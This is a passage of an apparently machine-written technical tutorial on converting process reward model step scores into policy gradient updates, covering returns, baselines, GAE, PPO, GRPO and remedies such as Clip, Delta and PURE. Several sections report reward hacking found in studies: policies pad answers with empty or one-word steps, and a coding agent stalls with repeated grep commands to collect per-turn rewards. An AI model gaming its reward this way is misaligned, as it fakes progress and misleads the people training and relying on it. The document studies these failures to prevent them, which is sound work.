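# Turning per-step reward-model scores into policy gradient updates

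## Step scores, returns and policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For a maths problem, the simplest grade is an outcome reward, which is 1 if a checker confirms the final answer and 0 if not. A solution may run to several hundred tokens (the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time), and a single score for all of them doesn't show which part was responsible for the result. A process reward model (PRM) is a second learned model that gives more detailed feedback. It takes the prompt and the steps written so far and scores the latest step. A step is usually a line or short paragraph of reasoning, or one action of an agent that uses tools.

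In a well-known demonstration, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps, trained a PRM on them, and used it to pick the best of 1,860 sampled solutions to each problem. The pick was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They deliberately did not train the solution-writing model against the PRM's scores. Such training requires a weight for every token, rather than the one number per solution needed to choose among finished solutions, and there are several reasonable ways to turn step scores into token weights. The choice matters in practice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that PRMs often beat outcome-level reward models at selecting answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement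 learning is less clear and that severe reward hacking (a rising score without better work) sometimes comes with them.

### What a step score estimates

Write $x$ for the prompt and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the steps of a response. The score of step $k$ is

$$u_k = \mathrm{PRM}(x, z_1, \dots, z_k),$$

usually a number between 0 and 1. Take two invented responses to the same maths problem. Response A reaches the right answer in three steps, with scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Response B takes five steps, goes wrong in the fourth and ends on a wrong answer. Its scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3.

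The meaning of the 0.2 depends on how the PRM's builders made their training labels. It may be the probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and trained the PRM to predict the label after the step's last token. They supervised it only up to the first incorrect step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention, because it is hard to say what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error. Under this convention, no training label covers a step that comes after a mistake, so Response B's final 0.3 is an extrapolation.

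Step correctness is also less well defined than it sounds. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) found no formal definition in the earlier literature and proposed one in which the final answer is correct if every step is correct, and wrong if any step is incorrect. This definition doesn't account for solutions in which a later step corrects an earlier mistake.

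Alternatively, the score may estimate the chance of eventual success from this point on. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) made labels of this kind without human annotators. A "completer" model takes the solution up to step $k$ and finishes it several times, and a program counts how often the answer comes out right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the estimate as

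$$\hat v_k = \frac{\text{completions from step } k \text{ with the correct answer}}{\text{all completions from step } k}.$$

In *Math-Shepherd*, the soft estimate for a step is the fraction of completions that succeed. The hard estimate is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. A step with three successes in eight completions therefore has a soft estimate of 0.375 and a hard estimate of 1.

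A step's estimated chance of success depends on the completer as much as on the step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that a completer may fix a flawed step and still succeed, which gives the flawed step a good label. *Athena* (2025) adds that strong completers can recover from wrong steps while weak ones can fail even from correct steps, so it keeps only labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained also keeps changing, so estimates made with an earlier completer gradually stop matching the current model's chance of success.

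The remaining option is to score the change in that chance. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step's reward should be the likelihood of a correct answer after the step minus the likelihood before it, measured under a separate "prover" policy. If the example's scores are chances of success, Response B's fourth step made progress of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and its fifth made progress of +0.1. The fifth step would therefore count as mildly good under this method, even though its score is low.

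Correctness, chance of success and progress differ even for a perfect PRM. A step that only restates the problem is correct, so its correctness score should be near 1. It leaves the chance of success unchanged, so its progress is about 0. Code that sums step scores will treat such padding very differently depending on which quantity the scores represent.

### Generation as a decision process

Text generation maps closely onto the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The state at position $t$ is the prompt and everything written so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$. The action is the next token, $y_t$. The policy is the model, with parameters $\theta$, which assigns that token the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. The next state is the current state with the new token appended.

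That last transition is deterministic. Once the model has chosen a token there is no further roll of the dice, and all the randomness in a response comes from the model's own sampling. (An agent that calls tools is different, since a search result or an error message also joins the prefix, and the derivation below survives that change.)

Because the state is the whole prefix, two responses that differ in one early token never share a state again, however similar their later reasoning. Training code can therefore almost never compare two actions from the same state, except at the prompt, where every response begins.

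Each action receives a reward $r_t$, and the return of the response is the sum of these rewards, $R(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$. Many treatments multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Shen and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ for the return because responses are finite, but they note that some implementations use a slightly smaller value in one part of the computation to reduce noise. If only the outcome is rewarded, $r_t$ is 0 for every token except the last.

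### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the expected return,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y), \qquad p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

A PRM's score for a fixed piece of text does not change when $\theta$ changes. What changes is the probability of that text, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can sum over every possible response. But $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and this identity turns the sum back into an average over sampled responses. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which gives

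$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

This is the REINFORCE estimator. For each token in a sampled response, it takes the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely and multiplies it by the return of the whole response. If a tool or other environment contributed text, the probabilities of that text would also appear in the product, but they do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero.

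Weighting every token by the full return is wasteful, because a token cannot affect rewards that came before it. Split the return at position $t$ into the part already collected, $C_t = \sum_{k<t} r_k$, and the return-to-go, $G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$. Given the state $s_t$, the amount $C_t$ is fixed, and only the choice of $y_t$ is still random. So the contribution of $C_t$ to the expected gradient is $C_t$ times

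$$\sum_{w} \pi_\theta(w \mid s_t)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(w \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(w \mid s_t)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_w \pi_\theta(w \mid s_t) = 0.$$

Here $w$ runs over the vocabulary, and the fraction is the gradient of the log-probability written out. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients cancel. Dropping $C_t$ leaves the expected gradient alone and changes only its noise:

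$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The past rewards in $C_t$ cancel because they are fixed before the model picks $y_t$. The same is true of any function of the state, $b(s_t)$, so subtracting one from $G_t$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Such a function is called a baseline.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the model chooses the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. The derivatives of their log-probabilities with respect to $p$ are $1/p$ and $-1/(1-p)$. Weighted by the tokens' probabilities, these sum to $1 - 1 = 0$, and multiplying both by the same $b$ leaves the sum at zero. If the amount subtracted is $b_1$ for the first token and $b_2$ for the second, the sum becomes $b_1 - b_2$. Subtracting an amount that depends on the action can therefore push the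 policy in a direction unrelated to reward.

Baselines matter more than usual with step scores, which tend to be positive. Without one, every sampled token gets a push upward, including the tokens of a bad step. The expected gradient is still right, since a larger push on better tokens lowers the share of the others, but a training batch holds only a few samples and the estimate is very noisy. The natural baseline is the average return from the current state, $V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$. Let $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$ be the average return once the model has also chosen $y_t$. The difference is the advantage,

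$$A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) - V^\pi(s_t),$$

which is positive for a token that did better than the policy usually does from that point. If returns from some prefix average 2.5, a return of 2.4 now lowers the token's probability a little, where the raw return would have raised it a lot. Practical algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate this quantity.

### Placing a step score on a token

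A PRM scores steps and the policy gradient needs rewards on tokens. The usual convention is to put the whole score on the step's last token. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, index their step rewards this way. With $e_k$ for the position of the last token of step $k$,

$$r_t = \begin{cases} u_k & \text{if } t = e_k \text{ for some step } k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

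The step's other tokens, whose rewards are zero, still get credit because return-to-go adds up all rewards from a token onward. Each token in step $k$ therefore gets $u_k$ plus the scores of all later steps. In Response A, every token of the first step has a return-to-go of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. Tokens of the second step get 1.7, and tokens of the third get 0.9.

Putting the score on the first token of a step would break this. The PRM needs the complete step as its input, so the score depends on tokens that the model has not yet written. If the slip in Response B's fourth step is in the middle of the line and the 0.2 is on the first token, the tokens that contain the slip would come after the score and receive only the 0.3 from the following step. The argument for dropping earlier rewards would also fail, because the "earlier" reward would not yet be fixed when the model chooses the later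 tokens.

An outcome reward goes on the last token of the response for the same reason. Trainers who use PPO commonly also add a penalty to every token's reward, $-\beta \log\left(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\right)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of an earlier model and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The average of the log ratio over sampled text is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from that copy.

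### GAE and PPO

One way to estimate advantages is to train a critic, a model $V_\phi(s_t)$ that predicts the return-to-go from each prefix. The critic gives a one-step error at every token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

with the value after the final token set to 0. If the critic were exact, the average of $\delta_t$ for a given token would equal that token's advantage. Real critics are approximate, and $\delta_t$ inherits their mistakes. The alternative, $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$, uses the rewards that actually arrived. It is not biased by a poor critic, but it carries the noise of every later token. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gave the field its usual compromise, known as GAE:

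$$A_t^{\mathrm{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step error remains. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and the sum is exactly $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$. (GAE also has a reading as a form of reward shaping, with the critic supplying the extra terms.)

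For a worked case, treat each step of Response A as a single action and suppose the critic predicts 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 before the three steps. The one-step errors are

- 0.9 + 1.6 − 2.4 = 0.1
- 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0
- 0.9 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.1

With $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which equal the returns-to-go (2.6, 1.7 and 0.9) minus the critic's predictions. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 0.125, 0.05 and 0.1. The advantages are small even though the scores were all high, because the critic's predictions were close to the returns.

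Real implementations work on tokens, where the decay is much steeper than in this example. In a 40-token step with $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, the error at the last token, where the PRM's score lands, reaches the first token with a weight of $0.95^{39}$, or about 0.14. The rest of the signal has to reach the first token through the critic's predictions at the tokens in between.

PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), deals with what happens after someone has computed the advantages. Sampling responses is expensive, so it pays to take several gradient steps on the same batch. But after the first step the model is no longer the one that wrote the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of new to old token probability,

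$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

and limits how much the model can gain by moving that ratio:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is no incentive to raise the probability of a token with positive advantage once the ratio passes 1.2, or to lower the probability of a token with negative advantage once the ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If a token with negative advantage has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term is smaller and the full corrective gradient still applies.

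At the start of each round the ratio is 1, so the gradient of $L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is the ordinary policy gradient weighted by $A_t$. Clipping limits the size of later updates but does not correct a badly chosen $A_t$. If the step scores favour the wrong response, PPO will still make that response more likely, through small updates.

### GRPO with an outcome reward

A critic for a language model is typically about as large as the policy, and Shao and colleagues note a further difficulty: when the only real reward arrives at the last token, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Their group relative policy optimization, GRPO, drops the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses (64 in their experiments), scores each one with a reward $R_i$, and compares them with one another:

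$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \quad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2}.$$

In the outcome-only version every token of response $i$ receives the same $\hat A_i$. The objective otherwise resembles PPO's. GRPO first averages the clipped term over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each response,

$$m_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\right),$$

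and then averages over the group and subtracts a KL penalty:

$$L^{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m_1(\theta) + \dots + m_G(\theta)}{G}\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The penalty has moved out of the per-token rewards and into a term of its own, which keeps it out of the advantage.

The group mean $\mu$ is a baseline for the prompt, the one state that all the responses share. It breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, since $\mu$ includes $R_i$. The effect is small because $R_i - \mu$ equals $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between $R_i$ and the mean reward of the other responses. Including $R_i$ therefore only shrinks the update, by 1/64 for a group of 64. Dividing by $\sigma$ is a separate step that rescales these differences by the spread of the prompt's rewards. If every response in the group is right, or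 every one is wrong, the numerators are all zero and the prompt contributes only the KL term.

Let Responses A and B form a group of two. Their outcome rewards are 1 and 0, so $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and the advantages are +1 and −1. All of Response B gets −1, including the three opening steps that the PRM scored at 0.9. If a later sample begins with the same three steps and finishes correctly, it will raise their probability again, and over enough samples each step will get roughly the right credit. A PRM is appealing because it could separate the fourth step from the first three within a single response. Shao and colleagues describe a GRPO variant that uses step rewards for this purpose, which also requires choosing how to normalize them.

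### Turning several scores into one

A trainer can use step scores individually, as rewards on tokens, or first reduce them to a single number for the response. Even with per-token rewards, the policy gradient implicitly ranks whole responses, because it raises the expected total. How the common reductions rank the two examples therefore matters in both cases.

| | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Last | Mean | Product |
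|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (correct) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Response B (wrong) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Response B, which reaches the wrong answer, scores higher only when the step scores are summed, even though the PRM in this example correctly gives the faulty step a clearly lower score.

When the scores are probabilities of correctness, their product is the probability that every step is correct, which is why Lightman and colleagues used it. They also tried the minimum. With neutral labels counted as positive, selecting by the product gave a correct solution on 78.2% of problems and selecting by the minimum on 77.6%. With neutral labels counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. These gaps are too small to favour either method. They noticed that the product is slightly biased against solutions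 with more steps. For example, five steps scored at 0.95 each give a product of 0.77, while twenty give 0.36.

Their comparison did not include the sum, and it was about choosing among solutions that a fixed model had already written. A policy gradient maximizes a sum of rewards, so placing raw step scores on the step-ending tokens and leaving the rest of the code unchanged means optimizing the sum, the only column in the table that puts Response B ahead.

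## Summing the step scores

The simplest way to train on a PRM's scores is to use them as they are, as rewards on the step-ending tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, state the resulting objective as the expected total over the $K$ steps of a response:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k\right].$$

Nothing fixes $K$ in advance. The policy decides where one step ends and the next begins, and when to stop. Write $\bar u$ for the average score over all the steps that the policy writes, which is the expected total score divided by the expected number of steps. Then

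$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[K] \times \bar u.$$

The policy can raise this product by writing better steps or by writing more of them. In the running example, Response A's return is 3 × 0.87 = 2.6 and Response B's is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. Response B has the higher return because it has two-thirds more steps, even though its average score is about a quarter lower. Its average would have to fall below 0.52 for its return to be lower than Response A's.

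A policy can usually raise the sum more easily by writing more steps than by improving them. Each score is at most 1, so a policy whose steps already average 0.9 can gain at most 11% from better steps. Writing twice as many steps with the same average doubles the sum, and only the token limit caps the number of steps.

### The value of one more step

After each step, the model either ends the response or continues. Writing one more step with score $u$ and then stopping adds $u$ to the return, while stopping immediately adds nothing. Continuing therefore gives a higher return whenever $u$ is positive, even if the step is bad. For example, a score of 0.1 may mean that the step is almost certainly wrong, but writing it still raises the return by 0.1.

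An outcome reward doesn't remove this incentive. If the extra step doesn't change the final answer, the response gets the same outcome reward with or without it.

Suppose Response B opens with five restatements of the problem, each with a score of 0.9, and the scores of its original steps stay the same. Its return rises from 3.2 to 7.7, even though the answer is still wrong. If the filler came after the faulty step instead, and the PRM still gave it 0.9, the faulty step's return-to-go would rise from 0.5 to 5.0. A critic that has learned to predict filler will subtract most of this increase. While filler is still rare, though, it leads to a higher return than the critic predicts, so writing it gets a positive advantage.

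The policy can raise the sum without adding new material. Splitting one line of algebra into two, for example, may produce two scores of 0.9 instead of one. Under a token limit, the largest sum comes from the shortest steps that the PRM still scores well.

### Subtracting a constant from every score

An obvious repair is to subtract some constant $c$ from each score, so that poor steps have negative rewards. The return becomes

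$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_k - c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k - cK.$$

This looks like a baseline, but it isn't one. The return-to-go at step $k$ falls by $c(K-k+1)$, and that amount depends on how many steps the model goes on to write. If all responses had the same number of steps, the subtraction would lower every return equally and leave the expected gradient alone. Since they don't, $c$ acts as a price per step, and a step pays for itself only if it scores above $c$. (Centring the scores on their mean has the same effect, with the mean as the price.)

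The table compares several prices. It adds a fourth response, a one-step guess with a score of 0.7.

| | Steps | Sum | Sum with $c = 0.5$ | Sum with $c = 1$ | Sum of log scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (correct) | 3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.43 |
| Response B (wrong) | 5 | 3.2 | 0.7 | −1.8 | −3.13 |
| Response B with five restatements | 10 | 7.7 | 2.7 | −2.3 | −3.66 |
| One-step guess | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.36 |

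At $c = 0.5$, Response A beats the original Response B but loses to the padded one. At $c = 1$, no step can raise the total, so padding only hurts, but the one-step guess now beats the careful correct solution. No value in between works, because any $c$ high enough to stop a restatement scoring 0.9 from raising the total also makes Response A's second step, which scores 0.8, lower it.

The last column uses the reward from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that defines the process reward as the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the return. The sum of the logs is the log of the product, so it ranks responses exactly as the product does, with the same bias against long solutions. Summing the probabilities themselves creates the opposite bias, toward long solutions.

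### A discount below 1

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a run of steps that all score $u$ has a discounted sum of at most $u/(1-\gamma)$, which is 18 for $u = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. This limits the gain from padding but doesn't eliminate it, because an extra step at the end still adds a positive amount.

A filler step at the beginning also delays every later step. If the response had a discounted return of $G$ and the filler step scores $u$, the new return is $u + \gamma G$, so the filler increases the return whenever $u > (1-\gamma)G$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, Response A has a return of 2.47 and Response B has 2.98. Adding one restatement at the start of Response B raises its return to 3.73, because the restatement adds 0.9 and the delay reduces the return by only 0.15.

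If a step earns no reward itself, its only direct effect on the discounted sum is to delay later rewards, which shrinks them. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, measured this on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps. They rewarded each turn by the change in the fraction of the task's acceptance checks that passed, so a turn that only looked something up earned zero. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a turn ten turns before the end receives 60% of the outcome reward, so early turns get less credit in a longer successful attempt than in a shorter one. *ProCredit* calls this a "length tax". Compared with agents trained by GRPO on outcomes alone, their agents made attempts that were 9% shorter with a 4-billion-parameter model and 20% shorter with a 9-billion-parameter model.

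The shorter attempts left out steps that the harder tasks needed. Setting $\gamma = 1$ raised the share of tasks completed by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. A discount therefore controls padding poorly. At 0.95, it barely lowers the value of a well-scored filler step, but it is enough to cut useful steps when step rewards are often zero.

### Padding under PPO

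Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed the effect of this incentive in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with PPO and tested it on MATH. One run used only the outcome reward, which they call the success reward. Another added the PRM's score at the end of each step. They weighted the success reward by 5 and the step scores by 1, and set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.1.

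Training with the success reward alone raised accuracy from 24.9% before training to 30.6% when the model always picked its most likely next token. With the summed step scores added, accuracy dropped to 11.2% after the first epoch and fell further in later epochs. The responses also grew longer and contained more steps. Many of the new steps were short and empty, and eventually the model wrote steps of a single word or emoji.

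In one case study, the problem was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The response opened with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Its return was 146.42. Each step can add at most 1 and the success reward at most 5, so, ignoring the KL term, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

Near the end of that response, the PRM gave the one-word steps scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The PRM was wrong about the empty opening steps, but it rated these later ones as poor, and they still added to the return. A more accurate PRM would therefore have reduced the gain from padding without eliminating it. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a related collapse, in which summed scores led a policy to produce more thinking steps and less solving.

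The heavy weight on success didn't prevent this. With a weight of 5, Response A gets 2.6 + 5 = 7.6. Response B gets 7.7 with its five restatements, so it outscores the correct Response A while still containing its mistake. A padded correct solution would score even higher, but a policy can learn to write restatements much faster than it can learn to solve problems it currently fails.

Gao and colleagues also tested the reward without any training. They padded a solution by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done." to the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence, and compared each padded version's return with the original's. Summed scores gave much higher returns to the versions with nonsense steps or repeated middle steps. A per-step penalty didn't reliably fix this. With enough repetitions of the last sentence, both the penalty and division by the number of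 steps gave the padded version a higher return. The test takes little compute, and anyone who plans to train on a PRM can first run it on a few dozen solutions.

### The Clip mechanism

The first of Gao and colleagues' two remedies, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and then cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(u_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

A step that scores at least $\eta$ gets 0, and a step that scores below $\eta$ gets its score minus $\eta$, which is negative. With $\eta = 0.8$, all three of Response A's steps get 0. Response B's steps get 0, 0, 0, −0.6 and −0.5, for a total of −1.1. The five restatements don't change that total, because their score of 0.9 is above the threshold. One-word steps with scores of 0.13 would each add −0.67.

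Unlike plain subtraction, Clip caps each step reward at zero. Without the cap, each restatement scored 0.9 would still earn 0.1, and fifty of them would earn 5, as much as a correct answer. The cap keeps the sum of the step rewards from exceeding 0, so no response can earn more than the success reward. The sum has no fixed lower limit. Each poor step can subtract up to $\eta$, so a long bad response can build up a large penalty.

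Clip leaves a milder incentive towards few steps, because a step can now lose reward but never gain any. The policy can also reduce the penalty by merging steps. If Response B put its entire solution into one step and that step scored 0.2, the penalty would be 0.6 instead of 1.1. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that learned to pack whole solutions into a single step, though the reward there was the fraction of steps that were correct.

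The success reward, however, encourages extra steps when they help. If an honest step lowers the summed step score by 0.05 on average and success is worth 5, writing the step raises the expected total reward when it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. The incentive to write the step is weaker when success has a smaller weight or when the model almost never solves the problem.

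Their second remedy, Delta, replaces each score with a difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the terms cancel when summed. The accuracies on MATH were as follows, where "greedy" means always taking the most likely token and "sampling" means drawing tokens at random from the model's probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
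| Success only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success + summed scores (first epoch) | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both remedies clearly prevent the collapse. The evidence that the PRM then improves on the success reward alone is weaker. The best greedy accuracy is 0.86 points higher than with the success reward alone, and the standard error is about 0.65 points for an accuracy near 30% on MATH's 5,000 test problems. The sampling results are more consistent. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With sampling, the combination of Clip and Delta beat the success reward alone on all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Its greedy accuracy was higher on five of the six, always by less than a point.

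*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses similar one-sided rules for agent rewards. It penalizes particular kinds of wasted step but never rewards a good one, so an agent can't increase its reward just by taking more steps. The penalties cover the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing (such as a timed sleep), commands that only print fixed text, and any step before the last that takes no action. These rules have no equivalent of a demanding $\eta$, so an ordinary useful step is not penalized.

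### The earlier success of Math-Shepherd

Summing step scores had already worked once, in *Math-Shepherd*, which trained policies using PPO with a reward at the end of each step. This method, called step-by-step PPO, raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a learned outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

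*Math-Shepherd* and Gao and colleagues disagree partly because they used different baselines. *Math-Shepherd* compared its PRM with a learned model that predicts whether a solution is correct, whereas Gao and colleagues used a program that checks the answer. A PRM can be more useful than the learned model and still add nothing to the checker. The difference in baselines doesn't explain why one policy improved while the other fell below its starting point.

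Several differences in training probably do:

- *Math-Shepherd* used learning rates of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ or lower. Gao and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for their 1.5-billion-parameter models, so each update could move the policy further towards padding.
- *Math-Shepherd* began with models fine-tuned on MetaMATH, a collection of worked solutions in a regular format. Policy gradients can only reinforce text that the model actually samples, and a model fresh from such data should seldom write filler. The run that collapsed for Gao and colleagues began with a general instruction-following model.
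- *Math-Shepherd* limited sequences to 512 tokens. This restricts padding without ruling it out, since 500 tokens still have room for a hundred five-token steps.

The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation, because *Math-Shepherd* used a smaller coefficient (0.04) than Gao and colleagues (0.1), which constrained its policy less. *Math-Shepherd* also gives no step counts, so a modest amount of padding could have gone unnoticed while accuracy rose. The two results are compatible if the incentive is always present but a short, cautious run ends before the policy learns to exploit it. Neither study isolates which difference mattered most.

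*VeriGate* (2026) sets the credit of earlier tokens in GRPO by summing the PRM's scores for later steps, because a single step score is noisy and the quality of later steps is further evidence of whether the step helped. This is reasonable when the continuations have similar numbers of steps. Otherwise, the sum also depends on how many steps follow, so a mediocre prefix followed by eight steps can get more credit than a good one followed by three.

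### Agents that are paid per turn

Padding is often easier for an agent than for a model that solves maths problems, because the agent can just repeat a harmless command. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO to fix bugs in real code repositories. The outcome reward was 10 for a fix that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for submitting no change and −2 for never submitting. Simple rules also added 0.1 for a well-formed action, 0.1 for a tool call that ran, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool.

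A valid shell command therefore earned 0.4 per turn. Submitting ended the episode, so the model could earn no more of these rewards. Five more shell commands earned 2.0, which offset the whole difference in reward between never submitting and submitting a fix that fails. The model rarely earned the reward of 10, since it solved only 0.2% of the test problems before reinforcement learning.

When Sun and colleagues simply added the rewards together, the total reward rose throughout training while the outcome reward fell. The share of attempts in which the agent submitted anything dropped from 47.6% to 19.4% after 25 training steps and to 1.4% after 100. The agent had learned to run the text-search command "grep" repeatedly until it reached the turn limit. This happened even though the rewards came from rules that measured exactly what they were meant to measure, not from a learned reward model.

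To fix this, they counted the turn rewards only if the agent submitted an actual change to the code. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps, but the share of problems solved stayed at 0.2%, so the condition stopped the stalling without making the agent better at fixing bugs.

Rewarding each turn doesn't always produce more turns. *FrameThinker* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about long videos over several turns, tried a flat reward of 0.2 per turn. The average number of turns rose to more than three, then fell suddenly around training step 270, when the model began to end its attempts early with random answers. *FrameThinker* attributes this to the instability of multi-turn training, made worse by the extra reward.

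A sum can work for agents if extra turns can't inflate it. In the AppWorld experiments, Ma and colleagues multiplied each change in progress by 0.5, so the turn rewards for a complete solution add up to 0.5 however many turns it takes. An agent gains nothing by undoing work and redoing it, because the two rewards cancel. With no discount, the 4-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 71.5% of the tasks in the standard test set, averaged over three training runs, compared with 66.3% for GRPO on outcomes alone. With the 35-billion-parameter model, the two methods completed 78.7% and 75.0%, but the best outcome-only method came within a quarter of a point of the 78.7%.

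## Using the worst, last or average step score

Adding up step scores lets good steps make up for a bad one, while taking the minimum doesn't. Response B's lowest score is 0.2 with or without its five restatements, and splitting one of its good steps in two doesn't change that. People who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score. *Stop Summation* argues that training should optimize the same score, and proposes a method for this called PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning).

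### PURE's objective and transform

PURE maximizes the expected score of the worst step:

$$J_{\min}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(u_1, \dots, u_K)\right].$$

Let $w$ be the position of the lowest score. The steps before $w$ led the model to the worst step, so they share its score. The steps after $w$ did not lower the minimum any further, so they get zero:

$$G_k = \begin{cases} u_w & \text{if } k \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } k > w. \end{cases}$$

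This rule is called min-form credit. Response A's lowest score is on its second step, so its three steps get 0.8, 0.8 and 0. Response B's steps get 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

Training code normally computes returns by adding up rewards. PURE leaves that code alone and changes the rewards that go into it:

$$u_k^* = \frac{e^{-u_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-u_j/T}}\, u_k.$$

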